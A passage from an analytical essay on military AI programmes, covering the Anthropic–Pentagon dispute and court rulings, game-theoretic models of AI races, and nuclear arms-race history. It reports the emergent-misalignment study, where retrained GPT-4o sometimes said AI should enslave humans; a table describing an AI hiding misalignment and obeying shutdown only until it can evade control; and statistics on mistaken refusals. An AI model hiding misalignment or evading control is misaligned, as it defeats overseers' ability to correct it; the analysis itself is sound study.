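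*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives some reason to fear that the habit would spread. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. But the effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

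That second result suggests that a laboratory might teach a model to deceive an enemy without making it deceive its own side, if the training examples made the legitimate purpose clear. But it comes from a small retraining experiment, and may not hold for a model trained extensively for war.

The speed of war is a separate problem because it may require completely autonomous systems, according to the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing the change. Bloomberg later reviewed the document, and NDTV published the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that people initiate actions at present, but that in future there may be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone.

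A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine because the doctrine describes what might come later. The Pentagon is preparing for that future, and on 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

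A person monitoring a fast system may have only seconds to notice a mistake, whereas the officer who stopped the nuclear-armed fighters at Volk Field in 1962 had time to drive onto the runway.

### An order to fire on survivors

A perfectly obedient system does whatever an authorised person orders. Alignment can require more than obedience, because the makers may intend limits that apply to commanders too.

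Suppose a commander orders an armed drone boat to fire on sailors clinging to the wreckage of a ship it has just sunk. Troops must refuse clearly illegal orders, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example. The drone boat cannot refuse, so it kills the sailors. An engineer checking its performance might find no fault, because it hit the people the commander chose, at the intended time and place. Whether the boat is misaligned depends on what its makers intended. If they meant it to keep to the laws of war, it is misaligned, but if they meant it only to obey, it is aligned even though it committed a massacre.

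Human crews are an unreliable but real safeguard against illegal orders. In June 1918 a German submarine captain sank the hospital ship Llandovery Castle and then attacked its lifeboats. Two of his officers took part, and in 1921 a German court convicted them, ruling that they must have known the order was illegal. The captain needed other people's help, and any of them could have refused or testified later.

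Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal blog post by an OpenAI employee, warns that a government could use AI agents that would never leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. The post also explains why giving an AI the ability to refuse might not be enough. If AI agents replaced the staff of the tax agency and its leaders ordered audits of their political enemies, each audit would look lawful, and an agent that saw only one case could not tell why the leaders chose that person. A human auditor who reads the news might work it out.

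An AI that can disobey for good reasons might also disobey for bad ones. One answer is to let it decline to act but forbid it to resist when people stop or correct it. If the drone boat declines to fire, its commander can still switch it off, inspect it or send a human crew.

| Kind of system | Lawful order to attack | Order to fire on survivors | Order to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Attacks | Attacks | Stops |
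| May decline unlawful orders | Attacks | Declines | Stops |
| Misaligned but hiding it | Attacks | Attacks | Stops until it can evade control |

An army that tested only for obedience would get the same results from an obedient system and one hiding its misalignment. Obedience in tests is therefore weak evidence of alignment, even for an owner who wants only obedience.

### What Anthropic refused

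In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set an AI's limits. The Pentagon was already using Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, and said the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web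 browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

He also wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that it was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic later repeated that it did not want a role in operational decisions.

The Pentagon argued that commanders must know in advance whether their software will carry out a lawful task. Commanders had some reason to worry about Claude. PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a special version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work, but kept its two limits. The Pentagon's position can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters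 can remove a government but have no say in who runs Anthropic.

Soldiers might come to see refusals as a defect even in a good model. Suppose a unit makes 10,000 lawful requests and 10 unlawful ones. The model correctly refuses all 10 unlawful requests but also mistakenly refuses 1% of the lawful ones, which is 100. About 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Officers would have good reason to complain, and the quickest remedy would be to train the model to refuse less often, which might also stop it from refusing the unlawful requests.

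The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label soon afterwards, and the department imposed it in March, which stopped other contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

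The June memorandum addresses part of the Pentagon's worry more narrowly. According to Small Wars Journal, it directs agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading essential systems without federal approval. Such a clause would forbid a company from switching off a model during a battle, but both sides could still agree on limits beforehand.

### What OpenAI accepted

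Within days of the dispute becoming public, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use. The contract excerpts it published permit use for all lawful purposes, but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only an "appropriate" level of human judgement, so this limit is harder to interpret than Anthropic's.

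Windows on Theory interprets OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as ruling out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses data the government buys. OpenAI would run its own safeguards on the models and place its own engineers with the Pentagon. It would start with the least risky uses and, for now, would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

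The post says these safeguards matter more than the wording of the contract, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether they will be enough and that classification makes abuse much harder to detect. The agreement does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and the post says the models may eventually help people select targets.

Anthropic and OpenAI objected to much the same uses, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out some uses that the law allows, while OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard and relied more on technical safeguards. If those safeguards blocked a lawful request in an emergency, the Pentagon could make the same complaint about OpenAI's models that it made about Claude.

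### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
| Ruling in 2026 | August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
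| Position in late November | Ruling still in effect | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no sound reason to think the company would sabotage its model. A senior official's remark to Axios before the designation, quoted in Scientific American, supports her view. The official said the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

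The Washington judges applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from doing national-security work. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

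Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No settlement has been announced.

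If the Washington ruling stands, a supplier that openly builds refusals into a military AI risks losing its defence business, so other suppliers have a reason to leave them out. The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. The public can argue about that only because Anthropic was a separate company that could publish its objections and sue. In a secret state-owned programme, the same disagreement might be between an engineer and a superior, and classification could stop the engineer from telling anyone else.

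### Two races with different dangers

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, thinks Washington is confusing two races and warns that this "invites catastrophe." In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) describes one as a familiar contest with China for economic and military power, and the other as a race to build superintelligence, in which the danger to everyone is losing control of the system.

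Beall wants the United States to win the first race by getting AI to its forces much faster, cutting work that took years to months. But he says nobody in America knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. For the second race he therefore recommends a treaty with China, classified tests for loss of control, and alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He is also open to a state project, though not for the purpose of beating China. He would prepare plans for nationalisation in case AGI development threatened the constitutional order.

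His distinction explains how the hopeful and worried views of military ownership can both be reasonable. An army may need a missile defence system that acts in seconds, and it can test that system against thousands of simulated attacks. It has no comparable reason to hurry an AGI whose failure might be irreversible, unless it fears that a rival will build one first.

Both races use the same general-purpose models. A model that helps staff plan an operation today may also help researchers build its more capable successor. A military owner would need separate standards for the two kinds of work, but Hegseth's January memorandum, in which he tells staff to put speed ahead of "imperfect alignment", does not provide them.

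## Do models of technology races favour secrecy or openness?

A secret programme changes what rivals know about each other, so it could either ease or worsen each side's fear that the other will build AGI first. In mathematical models of technology races, which effect is more likely depends mainly on how much a small lead is worth and whether anyone can keep the secret.

### A race that the highest score wins

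*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models build on it.

Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *µ*. The team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only that team's safety level then matters, because its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

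A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. But a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one when *µ* is small, so every team is tempted to be reckless.

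### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For a race between two teams, their equations give these choices:

| What the teams know | Safety they choose, up to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ* ÷ 2*e*, for both teams |
| Only their own | Own capability ÷ (1 + *e*) |
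| Everyone's | For the leader, its lead in capability ÷ *e* |

If the teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* is one half, which gives the formula in the table.

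When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from building an unsafe AI. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by trying to overtake it.

If *µ* is 1.8, enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 1.0, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. If they know everything, it also depends on how close the rival's capability is to the leader's.

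| What the teams know | Rival close behind, at 0.9 | Rival far behind, at 0.2 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Only their own | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone's | 90% | 20% | 45% |

The 90% figure shows why knowing about a close rival is dangerous. The rival could score 0.9 by taking no precautions. With an enmity of 1, it has nothing to lose by doing so, because it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. The leader can match a score of 0.9 only by cutting its own safety to 0.1. If the rival could score at most 0.2, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8.

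On average, the chance of disaster rises from 10% when the teams know nobody's capability to 40% when they know only their own and 45% when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and called it an information hazard, meaning a harm from spreading true information. Knowing nobody's capability is always safest in their model. But knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and cutting corners matters a great deal. When enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if the teams know everything and 56% if they know only their own capability.

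A secret military programme could not bring about the safest condition, in which no team knows its own capability. A programme that trains frontier models today can measure what they do, so it knows a good deal about its capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. In this example, secrecy could at best lower the risk from 45% to 40%.

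### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one that allows for luck. A team whose score is *k* higher than its rival's has a 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mk*)) chance of winning, where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins half the time if *m* is 0, 62% of the time if *m* is 5, and 99% of the time if *m* is 50.

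Revealing capabilities then has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one is unlikely to catch up however many corners it cuts. Teams that discover they are close cut their safety sharply. Solving the equations for the same two pairs of teams, with *m* at 5, shows how luck changes both cases:

| Chance of disaster when both teams know everything | Rival at 0.9 | Rival at 0.2 |
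|---|---|---|
| Highest score always wins | 90% | 20% |
| Luck matters (*m* = 5) | 59% | 30% |

The close teams are more careful than before because cutting corners now improves their chance of winning only slightly. The distant pair is more dangerous because, although the leader keeps its safety at about 0.83, the weaker team's safety is only 0.26 and it now wins about a quarter of the time.

Over all possible pairs, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Teams that know only their own capability can't tell when they are far apart, so they keep taking risks even when chance has made those risks less worthwhile. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), simulated races with a *µ* of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Openness was more dangerous than secrecy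 only when *m* was above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The draft suggests that the race would be highly decisive if developers could reach AGI by using known methods with more chips and data, because the developer with the most chips would almost certainly win. In that case, hiding capabilities would reduce the danger. If there are many possible routes and nobody knows which will work, openness is safer. AI companies now make progress both by scaling up known methods and by exploring new ones, so the models give no clear answer.

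In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the older model's prediction. This is only weak evidence for openness, since the companies might have invested more in safety if they had known less about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

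Another change to the older model lets the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster. The more that carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each team suffers less of the harm from its own recklessness and can rely on the other's precautions. This assumption is probably more realistic for AI, since a secret programme that came second would still own a powerful system, and its generals might use it.

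### Secrecy and enmity together

A secret programme would hide its capability from rivals, but it could make them more hostile. A state may fear for its independence if an enemy builds AGI first, whereas a company beaten by a competitor may lose most of its business. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

In the older model, a small rise in enmity cancels the benefit of secrecy. Suppose *µ* is again 1.8 and two open developers have an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 25%. If they hide their capabilities and their enmity stays the same, it falls to 23%. If their enmity also rises to 1, because they now work for armies hostile to each other, it climbs to 40%. A rise in enmity to about 0.57 is enough to cancel the benefit.

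These values are invented, and two armies might be hostile whether or not they kept their AI secret. But the comparison uses the all-or-nothing rule, which favours secrecy most. In a less decisive race, hiding capabilities would raise the risk even without an increase in enmity.

Both models also assume that every team knows as much as the others. Neither covers a military programme that reads what open companies publish but tells them nothing. Such a programme would know whether it had a comfortable lead, and could slow down if it did, but its rivals would not know whether they could catch up.

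### Slowing down together

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, teams choose their level of safety only once. Real developers watch each other for years and can speed up or slow down in response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this. Each can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a full race. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster is possible that would permanently end both companies' profits.

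The companies may hold back purely out of self-interest. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. If the risk is high, the leader stays close to what safety research can handle, because it would lose everything in a disaster. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the companies hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, and found that restraint became harder to sustain. The longer a company can hide its progress, the more it gains by secretly speeding up. Suppose both companies are working at half speed. If one secretly returns to full speed and the other notices after six months, the first has gained a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the other notices only after two years, the lead is worth a year.

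A classified programme might never announce its systems, so its progress could stay hidden for much longer than a company's. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their model makes hidden work look safer than it is, because it assumes that capabilities cause no danger until a company deploys them. However, the AI behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was still an internal research model.

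*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem. When the risk of disaster is high, each company would like to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If they can't monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

These results count against secrecy more strongly than single-choice models do, because they concern the agreements that could end a race. Even if secrecy makes two rivals slightly more careful at first, it could later stop them from agreeing to slow down.

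### People playing the race for money

Models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran a company in a race against one other player and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

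| Player's choice | Progress | Payment if the rival chose Safe | Payment if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 step | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 steps | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. For a player who had chosen Unsafe every time, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for players who had mixed their choices.

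Choosing Unsafe always earned more within a round, and it could make sense even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who always chose Safe would earn only 5.4 units, while one who also chose Unsafe would earn 6.8 on average. Two players choosing Unsafe would therefore earn far more if they both switched to Safe, but neither would gain by switching alone.

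Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction, though participants did take somewhat fewer risks at 60% and 90% than at 10%.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of a player doing the same more than doubled. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe in only one version of the main analysis, and only after both players had just chosen Safe. The researchers found these patterns while exploring the data, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

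The experiment provides little direct evidence about secret programmes, because the players could always see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk. If people mainly copy a rival's visible recklessness, secrecy might make them less reckless. But it would also hide a rival's caution, which players copied too. An experiment that hid the rival's moves from some pairs could show which effect is larger.

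A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a misaligned AGI built by one state could harm everyone. That might make governments more careful than the players, or less careful if they expect other countries to bear much of the harm. Governments also have advisers, treaties and years to think. Still, the experiment suggests that a state could be drawn into reckless development even if it isn't unusually willing to take risks.

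### What happened to secrets in simulation games

Simulation games allow more complicated behaviour, including theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. They could keep their research and policies secret, and a facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

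When the companies in these games made all their research public, they still almost always raced each other. But secrecy rarely lasted. Stealing a rival's model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events, and a secret project's success often depended on whether its owner could hack others or keep them out. Some teams discovered near the end of the game that a rival had stolen the work they were relying on.

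Discovering a secret project could also start a conflict. In quite a few games, the second-placed team attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, sometimes after learning of its progress by spying. The facilitators thought that building up cyber weapons, which teams could do in private, was more destabilising than building up armed forces in public.

Secrecy also undermined agreements, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict. In a few games, teams agreed on a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly. The facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. No team chose to delay its own most advanced system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

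The games are more useful for finding possible outcomes than for estimating how likely they are. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and the rules invited them to act in secret and steal from each other. Real governments might be more cautious because they would have to live with the consequences, but they also have large intelligence agencies whose job is to steal such secrets.

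### Assumptions that decide the answer

The case for secrecy in these models depends on the secrets being kept. Theft can make a rival more capable as well as reveal how capable the programme is. In the worked example, stealing the leader's model might take a rival from 0.2 to 0.9. If the leader found out, it would cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 90%. A thief that copied the model without its safeguards would add a further danger.

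Secrecy also forces teams to estimate their rivals' capabilities. The two models of a single choice assume that each team knows the range of its rival's possible capabilities, if not the exact value. Intelligence agencies may instead assume the worst, as they have in past arms races. If the leader in the example wrongly believed that its distant rival was at 0.9, it would cut safety by the same amount and run the same 90% risk, even though no rival was close.

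The number of teams also matters. Suppose a state starts a secret programme alongside two companies instead of replacing one of them. With *µ* at 1.8 and an enmity of 1, the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model rises from 45% for two open teams to 55% for three teams that know only their own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly concluded that when more firms share an industry's fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

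The model also depends on the assumption that safety slows teams down. Otherwise every team would choose complete safety, whatever it knew about the others. This assumption is only partly true of AI. Testing a finished AI model for months delays its release, but training AI models to follow instructions made them both safer and more useful. Secrecy would also preserve little safety if, as Kokotajlo now believes, developers have hardly any left to give up for speed.

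The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also assume that makers know how safe their AI is. In these models, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.6 gets a system with exactly a 60% chance of working as intended. A secret programme would be less likely to know how safe its system is, because fewer people could examine the evidence.

A small error of this kind could reverse the result. In the worked example, secrecy lowered the average risk from 45% to 40%, so 60% of the AIs built in secret would work. If one in ten of those had a fault that outside reviewers would have caught, only 54% of all the AIs built in secret would work, and the risk would be 46%. Open developers miss faults too, so the comparison depends on how many more the secret programme would miss.

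## What did secrecy do to past arms races and arms control?

Governments have often had to guess how far their rivals had got. Twice in the last century the United States hurried to build a dangerous weapon because it overestimated an enemy's progress. Haydn Belfield describes both cases in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) as a warning to people who work on AI.

### The race against Germany

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army was soon paying for research on it. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of the danger. Roosevelt approved a serious bomb programme in October 1941.

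The German programme shrank just as the American one began to grow. According to Belfield, Hitler decided in June 1942 not to pursue a large effort. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also could not promise that a nuclear explosion would leave the atmosphere intact, the danger Teller raised in Berkeley that summer. Small German teams kept trying to build a working reactor until 1945 but never succeeded.

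British intelligence had largely ruled out a big German atomic bomb programme by early 1944. American officials wanted firmer proof and got it that November, when scientists travelling with the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The discovery hardly affected the Manhattan Project, which continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Joseph Rotblat, who later deduced Castle Bravo's design from its fallout, went to Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944 a British colleague told him there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. Belfield calls him the only scientist who resigned. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Belfield quotes, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he revealed his reasons, in case others followed him.

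Secrecy alone cannot explain why the other scientists stayed at Los Alamos. A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that, by Rotblat's own account, they had access to the information that made him leave. In that 1985 account, Rotblat wrote that many of them were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

American secrecy may even have done some good. German physicists thought they were ahead of everyone else. Britain was holding ten of them in August 1945, and at first they doubted the news that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima. If Hitler had known about the Manhattan Project in 1942, he would have had more reason to fund a German bomb, though Germany might still have lacked the resources.

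Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The project took 0.4% of national income in its most expensive year, which he thinks would have been hard to justify in peacetime. But British scientists had already concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so another country might have built one within a few years of the war.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. Ellsberg recalled that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later. Several hundred might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the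 ground.

Ellsberg had joined RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, and spent seventy hours a week on this problem. He doubted that he would live to collect RAND's generous pension, so he did not sign up for it.

The Soviet lead did not exist, although Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg remembered a secret 1961 estimate that the Soviets had exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. The September 1961 estimate, since declassified, gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. Either force would have been far too small for a disarming attack.

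Some officials had doubted the gap for years. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but Eisenhower could not cite the photographs without admitting to the flights. The Army and Navy also disagreed with the higher estimates. Officials sidelined their objections, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. Voters knew little of this in 1960, when John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. Photographs from the Corona satellites largely settled the question in 1961, and that October a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was ahead.

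The United States kept building anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone. Telling the truth also had a downside, because it exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Ellsberg thought the speech helped provoke the largest nuclear test in history nine days later, but Khrushchev had announced that test before the speech. The exposure more plausibly encouraged him in 1962 to put missiles in Cuba, where shorter-range weapons could make up for the long-range ones he lacked.

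### Was it reasonable to race?

A reader objected that Belfield was judging these decisions with hindsight. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the consequences of being wrong would have been terrible. Belfield agreed, and the *Bulletin* article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead that year, given what they knew.

The same reasoning gives weaker support to an AI race, because hurrying is more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a misaligned AGI but is certain to beat a rival who is racing. If losing to that rival would be half as bad as a misaligned AGI, hurrying makes sense only if the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 20%. The physicists of 1942 saw much less danger in their own project, so a smaller chance of a German bomb was enough to justify it.

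Another reader pointed out that two chosen cases do not establish a pattern. Governments also underestimate their rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Belfield accepted the criticism and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale. He has other examples. In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and produced only 93 in total. Soviet officials made a similar mistake about American biological weapons. Nobody has counted all the cases, so it is unclear which error is more common.

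The two cases are stronger evidence that arms programmes are hard to stop. American leaders learned in 1944, and again in 1961, that the enemy was behind, but the American programmes continued. By then they had staff, factories and new purposes, and secrecy kept most outsiders from asking whether the original reason still held.

The United States may again be overestimating a rival. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, a secret American programme could push China into racing. But China would also appear restrained if it were hiding a programme well.

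### Whom did secrecy keep out?

The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet intelligence had been receiving documents about it for years.

Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's staff but gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Ted Hall, who volunteered to spy at 19, each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Receiving the design from two sources reassured Soviet scientists that the FBI had not planted a false one.

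The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the Manhattan Project's security officers achieved only some of their aims. They kept out German and Japanese spies, and kept the public, politicians and most of the project's own scientists from learning its full scope. But they failed to keep out spies for the Soviet Union, then an ally. General Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress might cut off his money or investigate him after the war, and this may have drawn attention away from Soviet spying. The FBI and Army intelligence, which shared the job of catching spies, were also hostile to each other.

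Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb in August 1949. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the project, thinks that without spying it would have taken two to three years longer, until 1951 or 1952. Michael Gordin questions whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, though he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's view seems more likely, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But the Americans also helped the Soviet project by publishing an official account of their own, the Smyth Report, days after Hiroshima.

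Spying could save an AI rival more time than it saved the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and factories to make plutonium before they could use the stolen design. A state that copied a model's weights could run the model at once if it had enough chips. A secret programme with poor security might therefore lose its own legislature's scrutiny and still fail to keep its work from a rival, as Kokotajlo fears.

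### Why states refuse inspections

An agreement to stop or slow an arms race needs some way to catch cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that inspection is usually the main obstacle. Each state wants to see enough of the other's weapons to be sure the other is complying, but inspectors may also learn where those weapons are and how to defeat them. Agreement is possible only if each state can safely allow enough inspection to catch cheating.

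Iraq's experience gave states a reason to fear that weapons inspections could help an enemy spy on them and attack them. In the 1990s American intelligence reportedly used United Nations weapons inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those services in December 1998.

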